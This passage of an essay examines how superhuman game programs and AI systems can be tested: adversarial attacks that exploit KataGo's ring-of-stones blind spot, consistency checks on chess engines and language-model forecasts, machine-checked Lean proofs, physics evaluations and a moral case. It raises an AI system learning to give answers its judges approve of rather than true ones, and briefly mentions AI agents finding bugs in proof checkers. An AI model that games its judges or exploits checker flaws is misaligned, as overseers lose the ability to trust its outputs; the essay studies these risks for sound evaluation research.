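Population-based training is a more ambitious option that nobody seems to have tried on a Go program of KataGo's strength. In one version, PSRO, the developers keep a collection of players, calculate a mixture of them that is hard to beat, train a new player to beat that mixture, and add it to the collection. An exploit such as the cyclic attack could then arise during training, and later players would have to learn to stop it. A related method, DeepNash, is designed to produce play that no opponent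 can exploit, and it has worked well in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go's. But the population would still have to discover the attacks, which was the part of the nine rounds that took the most resources.

A defender could also deny the attacker a fixed target. Every attack described here was trained against a frozen network for weeks or months of computing time. The operator of a Go server could update its program while an attacker was still learning, or watch for players who keep testing variations of the same trick. Neither measure would protect a downloadable program, because an attacker can keep an old copy and practise against it for as long as necessary.

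## Finding errors without knowing the right answer

In a *consistency check*, the tester asks a program two related questions whose correct answers must agree in some way. If the program's answers don't agree, at least one is wrong, and the tester can see this without knowing the right answer to either question. Unlike an adversary, which exposes mistakes by winning games, a consistency check doesn't need a final score to learn from or a lot of computing power. Software engineers call the same idea *metamorphic testing* and use it on programs whose output nobody can check directly.

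Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for systems that outperform their judges. They write the rule as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here x₁, x₂, … are the inputs, and f(x) is the program's answer to input x. P is a relation between the inputs that a person can verify, and Q is a relation that the true answers must satisfy whenever P holds. If P holds but the program's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

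Suppose a chess player is in check and has only one legal move. The player has no choice, so the position has the same value before and after the move. If an engine rates White's prospects at 0.4 before the move and −0.2 after it, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), at least one rating must be off by 0.3 or more, half the gap between them. Comparing the ratings does not show which one is wrong, or whether both are.

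### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela with four relations of this kind. Besides the forced move, they used board symmetry, since rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling does not change the game. They also swapped the two sides' pieces and the player to move, which should leave the mover's prospects the same. Finally, they played Leela's recommended move, which should hardly change the evaluation if that move is the best one.

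Leela examined 400 positions per evaluation, enough for superhuman play. The rotation test used random positions with four pieces on each side, and the other tests used middlegame positions from master games. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | Gap above 0.1 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
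| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

A gap above 0.5, enough to separate a likely win from an even game, appeared in about 180 of the pawnless positions and 120 of the recommended-move cases. The count for pawnless positions is probably higher partly because the researchers compared several transformed boards and recorded the largest gap, and partly because such positions seldom occur in Leela's own games.

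One failure came from a master game in which Leela, playing Black, recommended a rook move. It estimated Black's winning chances at 68% before the move and 0% after it, because the move let White force checkmate. The recommended-move check can expose such blunders because the second search starts from the position after the move and uses all its computation there.

More search reduced the failures, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues increased Leela's search eightfold, to 3,200 positions, recommended-move failures fell by a factor of 3 for gaps above 0.05 and about 6.6 for gaps above 0.25. On a log-log plot, the failure rate falls in a nearly straight line as search increases. If that trend continued, reducing the failures a hundredfold would take between about 160 and 6,000 times as much search.

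The researchers also used a genetic algorithm to search for failures. It started with 1,000 random pawnless positions, kept those that Leela rated most differently after a half-turn of the board, and combined and altered them over up to 20 generations. With Leela searching 1,600 positions per rating, random sampling found gaps above 0.75 in 0.01% of 50,000 positions, while the genetic algorithm found them in 0.09% on its first run and 0.2% on its second. The ninefold difference between random sampling and the first run is imprecise, because 0.01% of 50,000 is only about five positions. But the increase is consistent with the experience with KataGo, where a search for failures revealed much more than years of ordinary games.

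### Inconsistency and playing strength

A stronger engine is not always more consistent. Fluri and colleagues ran two versions of Stockfish 15.1, one with a neural network and one with the older hand-written evaluation, and adjusted their search until both were about as strong as Leela. The neural version had gaps above 0.5 on 1.1% of recommended moves, and the hand-written version on only 0.2%. The hand-written version needed about 50 times as much search to reach the same strength, which seems to explain its greater consistency. When the researchers cut its search to match the neural version's, its failure rate rose to 1.2%. Comparing these rates with Leela's would be misleading, because Stockfish's scale reaches −1 or 1 well before the engine has found a forced win.

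Researchers disagree about whether such failures matter. An earlier study by Méndez and colleagues found many inconsistencies in Stockfish 15 when it looked ten half-moves ahead. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) reproduced them but objected that serious players search much deeper and that many of the test positions were artificial. When they used 21,000 positions from real games and a depth of 20, differences in evaluation of more than about 0.3 of a pawn almost disappeared. They also analysed 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every one the evaluations stopped conflicting beyond some depth.

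The team traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Transforming a position reorders its list of legal moves, so the search explores different lines first and drops different ones. When the team forced the same order on both versions of a position, most differences vanished. They concluded that the inconsistencies are a normal feature of the search and not a bug.

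This gives Stockfish's developers a good reason not to look for a faulty line of code, but a user can still get a wrong number from a program that works as designed. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish 15 at depth 20 put White 0.66 of a pawn ahead, a slight edge. With the colours swapped, it put Black 2.17 pawns ahead, a nearly decisive one. The discrepancy faded after depth 25. Even so, agreement at greater depth is limited evidence that the evaluation is correct, because an engine that misjudges a fortress would probably show the same false advantage in the colour-swapped position.

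### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues chose two further tasks in which the right answer is unknown or disputed. In 2023 they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events years ahead. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, rewording a question should not change the answer, and predicted world records should not get worse over time. Forecasts for two events A and B should also satisfy Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 broke the rule about opposites by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases, and its score on a measure of violations of Bayes' rule was above 0.2 in 58.8% of cases.

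The researchers also had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and asked again. For 78 suspects, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. One can tell that this is wrong without knowing which suspects deserved bail.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still contradict themselves. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on the next day's return of a stock. They treated each probability as the price of a bet and calculated how much a gambler could win for certain. Such a set of bets is a *Dutch book*, and one exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the forecasts. The guaranteed profit is

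profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to event i, bᵢ is the amount bet on that event (negative for a bet against it), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. In one especially bad case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The two separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A gambler who bets a third of a unit on each range and a third of a unit against the combined range gains (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

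The average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least coherent. The models' accuracy varied much less, but ranking them by accuracy gave a similar order to ranking them by coherence, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence is some evidence of accuracy when comparing models, but it doesn't guarantee it. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

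A check also reveals more if the tester asks related questions separately, because a model that sees them together can make its answers consistent. In further tests on one model, the incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in a single prompt. This effect may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle nested and mutually exclusive outcomes reliably.

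Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to repair contradictions in the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 system with web search. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), so lower is better.

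| Method | Violations that remained | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the forecasts to a consistent set | None | 2.8% better |
| Language model without special training | None | 4.0% worse |
| Language model trained to reconcile forecasts, using the reasoning behind them | 10–18% | 9.3% better |

The method that left some contradictions in place improved accuracy more than the two that removed them all. Without access to the forecaster's reasoning, the trained model's gain shrank to 2.7%. The benefit seems to have come largely from reconsidering the evidence, which the contradictions prompted.

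Improving one kind of consistency can harm another. A prompt that made GPT-4 consider each question together with its opposite cut the rate of large inconsistencies between the two answers from 10.9% to 2.9%, but raised the rate between reworded versions of the same question from 12.5% to 17.3%. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on real outcomes improved most kinds of consistency but worsened consistency between opposites. A developer who trains a system to pass a fixed set of checks therefore cannot assume that it will pass others.

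### Language models at the chessboard

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied similar checks to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model evaluated chess positions written as lines of text. One check used 500 pairs, each made up of a pawnless position and the same position rotated by 180 degrees. No model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the pairs.

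Many of these failures came from misreading the board. Across the six models, 1,367 rotated positions got no evaluation. In 1,324 of those cases the model rejected the position as illegal or impossible, often because it misread the position as having a second king. Before rotation, the same positions had produced only 355 missing evaluations. In the usual notation, Black's home rows come first and White's last, so a rotated position looks unfamiliar as text even though it is equivalent on the board.

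The study also shows how an average can hide failures. GPT-5.1's average gap after rotation was about 25 pawns and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 6. But the averages left out any pair with a missing answer or a claim of forced mate, so GPT-5.1's covered 366 pairs and Claude's only 48. Both models gave consistent answers to few of the 500 pairs, but the averages alone make Claude look far more stable. The test is also flawed because nearly half the original positions allowed castling and the rotated ones did not. Five of the six models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the reasoning models of 2026.

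In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used an opponent to find failures. They trained 24 small networks to continue written chess games and tested whether the networks had learned the rules. The rules determine whether a move is legal, so a violation here shows both that there is an error and which answer is wrong. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

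The opponent played only legal moves, each time choosing the one that made an illegal reply most likely. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, it forced an illegal move in just under 40% of games, compared with 11% for an opponent that moved at random. Those games started from openings in the training data. When Balogh and Jelasity instead started games with 30 random moves by each player, the success rate rose to 86%. The network had appeared to have learned the rules because its games usually stayed in familiar positions. None of the 24 networks was reliable against this opponent.

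### Two extra stones in Go

Go allows a different kind of check, because a late position often contains points where another stone makes no difference. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two such stones to positions from recorded games and looked for cases where a Go program then made a clearly worse move or misjudged who was winning. With KataGo examining 50 positions per move, they found an altered position that led to a losing move in 68% of the games they tried. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, and a game counted towards the 68% if just one of them led to a losing move.

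A person can often tell that a stone deep inside settled territory changes nothing, but the search covered too many positions to check by hand, so the researchers used KataGo with 800 visits as an *examiner*. They kept a pair of positions only if the examiner's estimates of the winning chances differed by at most 10 percentage points. To make the examiner more reliable, they had it evaluate the move it had rated best before they added the stones.

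Three amateurs then reviewed 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could confirm all of the program's mistakes when it had played without search, but only 70% when it had used search. Search removed the crudest errors, and those that remained were harder for weaker players to recognise.

Wang and colleagues objected that the test is unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, so the extra stones make it look as if KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues found signs of the same problem, since the attack succeeded less often when they averaged the network's output over two orderings of the recent moves. They also acknowledged that, unlike the cyclic adversary, they had no way to steer a program into these positions.

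### Whether these checks would have caught the cyclic weakness

Nobody appears to have run these checks on the positions where KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, so the following analysis is based on how the error behaves.

Rotating the board would miss it. Let y(x) be the true value of a position x, f(x) KataGo's estimate and e(x) = f(x) − y(x) its error. If g is a rotation, the true value stays the same, so

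f(gx) − f(x) = e(gx) − e(x)

The rotation check measures only the difference between the errors in two estimates, so it misses any error they share. A ring of stones remains a ring when the board is turned, so KataGo can misjudge it the same way in both orientations. If it gives itself a 99% chance of winning a lost position each time, the difference is zero, although both estimates are wrong by 99 percentage points. KataGo by default averages its policy network's output over the symmetries of the board, and the cyclic attack still beats it, which is some direct evidence that the error survives rotation. Swapping the colours would probably fail for the same reason, since KataGo overrates both players' rings. The forced-move check has almost no use in Go because a player can nearly always pass.

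The recommended-move check could catch the error, but only near the end of the attack. Until then, KataGo rates its position equally highly before and after its own move. The two evaluations differ only when searching from one half-move later reveals the capture, and by then it is usually too late to save the ring. The check would be more useful to someone reviewing the game afterwards, who could work backwards from the sudden drop in evaluation to find the earlier misjudgement.

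The reviewer would also need games that contain such a ring. Suppose the reviewer takes one random position from each of 400,000 ordinary games. By David Wu's estimate, at most 400 of those games would contain a large ring whose safety is in doubt. If the check fails at five of the 250 moves in each of those 400, the sample would contain about eight failures caused by rings. If KataGo also failed as often as Leela for other reasons, at a rate of 0.03%, the reviewer would have to notice what those eight had in common among about 120 unrelated failures.

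Lan and colleagues' method has a less obvious problem, which is that the examiner is also KataGo. A stone that closes a ring can make KataGo's estimate jump even if it changes nothing important. The examiner's 800 visits are far too few to detect the cyclic attack, so its estimate would probably jump as well. The method would then treat the stone as important and discard the example.

A check designed for rings does work. Wang and colleagues in effect ran one when they changed a single stone to open a ring, because a person can verify that the two positions are nearly equivalent. But they knew which stone to change because they had learned of the weakness from the adversary. To expose an error, a tester has to change whatever causes it, and one who doesn't know the cause can only try many kinds of change.

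Consistency is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. An evaluator that is always right passes every valid check, so a single clear failure proves that a program is sometimes wrong. But a program that rated every chess position as a draw would pass all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks. Exposing its errors would require a source of right answers, such as an endgame tablebase.

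## What carries over to judgements that have no final score

Right answers are often harder to find outside games. Anyone who doubts a chess or Go program has fixed rules, a result that both players accept, trials that are easy to repeat, and an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes, all of which the cyclic attack relied on.

Other questions have only some of these features:

| Feature of games | Machine-checked proofs | Physics calculations | Conflicts between values |
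|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes, the rules of logic | Mostly, though wording can be unclear | No agreed rules for weighing values |
| Agreed result | Yes, once people have checked the statement | An expert's answer, which may be wrong | None |
| Cheap repeated trials | Yes | Yes | People can repeat the question but not the outcome |
| Opponents who look for faults | Yes | Some | Yes, but they may never agree on who won |

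### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof has all of these features if its author writes it in a language that a computer can check. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart. Leslie Valiant proposed this conjecture in the late 1970s, and Lance Fortnow explains it in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, or matrix. To get the *permanent*, one picks a number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for every possible selection. The *determinant* is the same sum with a minus sign in front of half the products. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 and the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2.

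A 20-by-20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant, so a computer needs only a few thousand steps. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only addition and multiplication. Anthropic's proof shows that for an n-by-n matrix, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c above zero. A polynomial such as n^k equals 2^(k · log n). However large k is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k · log n, so no polynomial number of steps is enough.

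*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its VP≠VNP proof before any mathematician had checked all of it by hand. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs. Lean's *kernel* is a small program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which requires no insight into why the proof works. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes that this check certifies the proofs to a standard well above what mathematicians normally expect of a journal article.

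Some of these proofs are too long for anyone to read. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November, has 17 million lines of Lean code. Dozens of people had compiled it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for accepting the proof. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, the code compiled, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers found the proof valid.

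People still need to vet the statement, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. For example, if the Lean definition of VP had not let a calculation reuse intermediate results, the code would have proved something weaker than VP ≠ VNP.

A bug in the checker would be like a blind spot, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding such bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers, but Breitner had never seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. One, con-leche, has a proof, relative to set theory, that its method cannot accept a false theorem. The developers also translated con-leche into another programming language, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) argues that the software underneath the two versions is very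 unlikely to contain the same bug. Comparing two Go programs gives much less assurance, because many Go programs share a blind spot and nobody has proved anything about their value networks.

Lean code is not automatically trustworthy. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a sign error led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code. But AI-written Lean code needs tests like those for the Riemann proof, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run them on OpenAI's collection.

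Machine checking lets experts accept a surprising result quickly. The exponential-time hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that every method for solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had used it since 1999 to derive many other results. In October 2026 OpenAI published a disproof, along with a machine-checked proof, written in Lean, of a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Fortnow had not verified the disproof himself, but wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". The commentators who watched AlphaGo play move 37 had no comparable check to rely on.

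Checking a proof can settle a theorem, but not a disagreement about what will follow from it. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow concludes in Computational Complexity that even after the VP ≠ VNP result, an answer remains “far out of reach for man or machine”. Aaronson thinks nobody knows whether an answer will come tomorrow or in a year.

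### Calculations with an answer key that may be wrong

Physicists usually check a calculation by comparing it with another one, which may also contain mistakes. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each with an answer that was easy to verify but hard to guess. They asked for numbers instead of formulas so that a computer could mark the answers. With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46.

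The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each case.

As a system improves, a growing share of its disagreements with its judges will be due to the judges' mistakes. Suppose that specialists get 6% of answers wrong and a system gets 20% wrong, independently. When they disagree, the system is right only about a fifth of the time. If the system's error rate falls to 2%, it is right in about three quarters of the disagreements, so a marker who still treated every disagreement as the system's error would usually be wrong.

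Re-examining only the disagreements misses any mistake that Astra and a specialist share, since their answers match. They could have made the same mistakes, because some specialists used AI tools to help solve their own problems.

The better systems' mistakes were also harder to notice. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas for a five-dimensional space-time in a four-dimensional problem, which would have been obvious to an expert. Opus made subtler errors, such as a wrong claim about how fast an infinite series converges. No system solved a problem that asked for an equation to produce a given curve. But the intended solution partly depended on bending the terms of the question, so even marking a final answer can involve some judgement.

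Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a theory and a question worth asking. In their experience, AI agents asked to propose new problems concentrate on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. They cannot quantify this, and physicists do not fully agree on which problems are interesting. An answer key would not help to decide whether an agent whose choices look odd has poor taste or has noticed something that physicists have missed.

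### A surprising verdict on a value conflict

People dispute whether conflicts between values have right answers at all. Some philosophers hold that moral questions have answers that everyone could get wrong. Others think a moral judgement expresses the commitments of the person who makes it, so two careful people can disagree without either being mistaken. Some also argue that certain values have no common measure, so one option can be neither better nor worse than another, nor exactly as good.

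This dispute affects how a system can be tested. The method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* assumes a right answer exists, even if nobody knows it. Suppose a system rates neither of two options, A and B, as better, and still does so after someone improves A slightly. If A and B were exactly equal at first, the improved A must be better than B, so the system's two judgements are inconsistent, but if the options have no common measure, the judgements can both be correct. A tester has to take a side in the philosophical dispute to know whether the system has made an error.

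In an invented case, a retired teacher in the early stages of dementia signs an instruction that doctors should not treat her for life-threatening infections once she no longer recognises her children. Years later she does not recognise them, but she enjoys music and meals and seems content. She then gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. All five members of the hospital's ethics committee want to treat her. An AI system that has advised them well recommends following her instruction.

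The verdict would look more like a move 37 if the system gave reasons that the committee could check. Suppose the members had assumed that the teacher never imagined being content with dementia. The system then points to letters in which she describes nursing her mother, who had dementia and was content, and says that this is why she signed. The members could read the letters and would lose their main reason for setting the instruction aside. It would also help if members with different moral outlooks came to accept the verdict after hearing the best case against it and still accepted it months later. Go professionals tested the early 3–3 invasion in a similar way when they used it in new positions.

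To look for a blind spot, the committee could change the case and ask again, as David Wu did when he traced KataGo's error to closed rings. The verdict should stay the same if they change the teacher's name or the order of the facts, but it should change if her son had pressured her into signing or if she had torn up the document a week later. If the system still recommended withholding antibiotics in those cases, it would seem to treat any signed instruction as decisive. That shortcut would work for most patients, just as KataGo's way of judging groups works for most groups.

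Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the committee starts with even odds that the verdict is sound. A sound verdict stays the same 95% of the time when irrelevant details of the case change. A verdict that comes from a blind spot stays the same 80% of the time, because a systematic error usually persists through such changes. Passing the test then raises the probability that the verdict is sound from 50% to only 54%, while failing lowers it to 20%.

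No result would show whether the committee judged the teacher's case correctly. If she gets antibiotics and lives contentedly for two more years, the members who favoured treatment will feel vindicated. Those who think the committee should have followed her instruction will reply that she had refused those two years. Replaying the case thousands of times would not help, because both sides already agree about what happened. Nor could the committee consult a stronger judge, as chess players consult a stronger engine, because nobody can rank moral judges without agreed results. Everyone could see KataGo's mistake once its ring of stones was captured, but a mistaken moral verdict may never become so obvious.

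Agreement between advisers can only partly make up for the lack of a final score. AI systems that learned from much the same text may share a mistake, and a persuasive system may convince people even when it is wrong. Titled chess players often preferred explanations that failed in a similar position. Debate has the same weakness, since the judge must be able to assess the point where the argument ends.

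The letters would give the committee good reason to reconsider. Without them, the main argument for following the system would be its record of good advice, but KataGo also had an excellent record despite serious weaknesses in its play.

### How far the argument from Go extends to other AI systems

Every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested in Go programs failed, even though Go should have been an unusually easy place to build a robust AI system. They point out that Go programs are far stronger than people and that an opponent can choose only from a limited set of legal moves. Go is also purely a contest, so in principle a program does not have to sacrifice ordinary performance to resist attacks. The researchers also started with a clear weakness that novices can easily learn to defend against. A system that accepts any text or image faces a far larger range of possible attacks, so making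 it robust should be harder.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats the attack as evidence against the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. Its author had been certain that Go programs understood when a group of stones is alive, because the idea is so basic to the game. The essay leaves open whether KataGo has one or two bugs or a vast number of misjudgements. Later adversaries kept finding new kinds of ring, and one found an unrelated trick, which makes an isolated bug less likely. An AI system's concept of consent could have similar gaps, even if it handled every ordinary case well.

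But KataGo had disadvantages that other systems may not share. Its attackers could practise against a fixed copy. It learned mainly by playing itself, and it could not reason in words or request help. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can watch for repeated attacks and update the model. Language models also learn from text by many people, whose views vary more than the play of a Go program and its copy. They can write out an argument, detect an absurd conclusion, and check with a person.

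These differences weaken the comparison, but each offers only limited protection. If a developer releases a model for download, anyone can attack a frozen copy of it. A Go network that learned from human games was also vulnerable to rings. Reasoning in words may fail, as KataGo's search did, if it relies on the same faulty judgement as the first guess. And a system will ask for help only if it detects that it needs help, which KataGo usually failed to do until it was too late.

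Another objection is that most people who ask an AI system for advice are not trying to make it fail, so the average error rate is a better guide for them than the worst case. The Go results matter most where someone profits from the system's mistakes, as in fraud detection.

Recent tests of language models suggest that stronger ones are more reliable, at least on fixed questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related prompts. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

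For those five models, the gap between what they could sometimes do and what they could do consistently was at most 19.5 percentage points. Across all 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. SimpleBench, a test of more than 200 questions, including trick questions, also shows models catching up with people. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The test's makers once wrote that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed out the claim.

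The lapses that Kelly's team measured mostly differ from KataGo's blind spot. The five best models had some success in every group of questions, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably. A complete blind spot would make a model fail every time, so it would not widen the gap between its best and its consistent performance. The errors in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers, are closer to what happened in Go, because extra reasoning helped far less with them than with text. More reasoning may give limited help to a model that has misread the picture, just as more search gave limited help to KataGo when its network misread the ring.

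Neither test includes an attacker who adapts to the model. KataGo's retrained networks also did well against the attacks they had trained on but lost to new adversaries. So these scores don't show whether a stronger language model is harder for a determined attacker to beat.

### From cases people can check to cases they cannot

People often trust an adviser on questions they cannot check because the adviser has done well on questions they can check. This is reasonable if both kinds of question require the same skill. Go professionals who studied with programs also improved in positions new to them, so what they had learned was fairly general. Astra's physics answers are even better evidence, because some were right when the specialists who set the questions were wrong.

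Chess endgames show that extrapolating from the cases we can check can work tolerably well. In Haque's tests, Leela with 400 visits made no mistakes with three pieces on the board and very few with five. Someone who could check only the three-piece endgames might have expected no mistakes with five, but trusting Leela would still have been sensible. The same reasoning failed badly for KataGo, because the adversary steered it into positions where it was likely to fail.

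The difficulty is that a good record says little about how different the other cases are. Let e₁ be a system's error rate on cases that people can check and e₂ its error rate on the rest. After 1,000 checkable cases without a mistake, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on e₁ of about 0.3%. To get from there to e₂, one has to assume a relationship such as

e₂ ≤ k · e₁

The 1,000 successes contain no information about k, and the upper bound on e₂ depends on k. If k is 10, e₂ is below about 3%, but if k is 300, the bound is 90%, which is useless.

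A system might also have learned to give the answers its judges will approve of, rather than the right ones. The two kinds of answer differ only where the judges are wrong, and the judges usually cannot tell when that is. If either kind of system would have passed all 1,000 cases, passing them does not show which kind this one is. This is a practical concern because developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers.

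The physics problems that specialists had solved incorrectly are valuable because a system that gave only the answers its markers expected would have repeated those mistakes. Astra did not repeat them. Researchers could create more such tests by giving weak judges problems with known answers and counting how often a system persuades them of a wrong answer.

A comparable test for moral judgement is hard to design. Researchers could train a model only on texts from a period when most writers accepted slavery, then see whether it concludes that slavery is wrong. Success would be impressive, but researchers would be judging the model's answer by today's moral opinion, which may also contain errors.

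Most value conflicts include some factual questions, and a system's record is a good guide to how far to trust it on those. In the teacher's case, the committee can check how well the system predicts recovery from pneumonia and how accurately it summarises patients' letters. If it disagrees with the committee because it expects a different medical outcome, and its past forecasts have been better than theirs, they should probably defer to it. If they agree on the facts and the system still gives her past wishes more weight than her present contentment, its forecasting record gives them little reason to adopt its view, and they would have to judge its argument for themselves.
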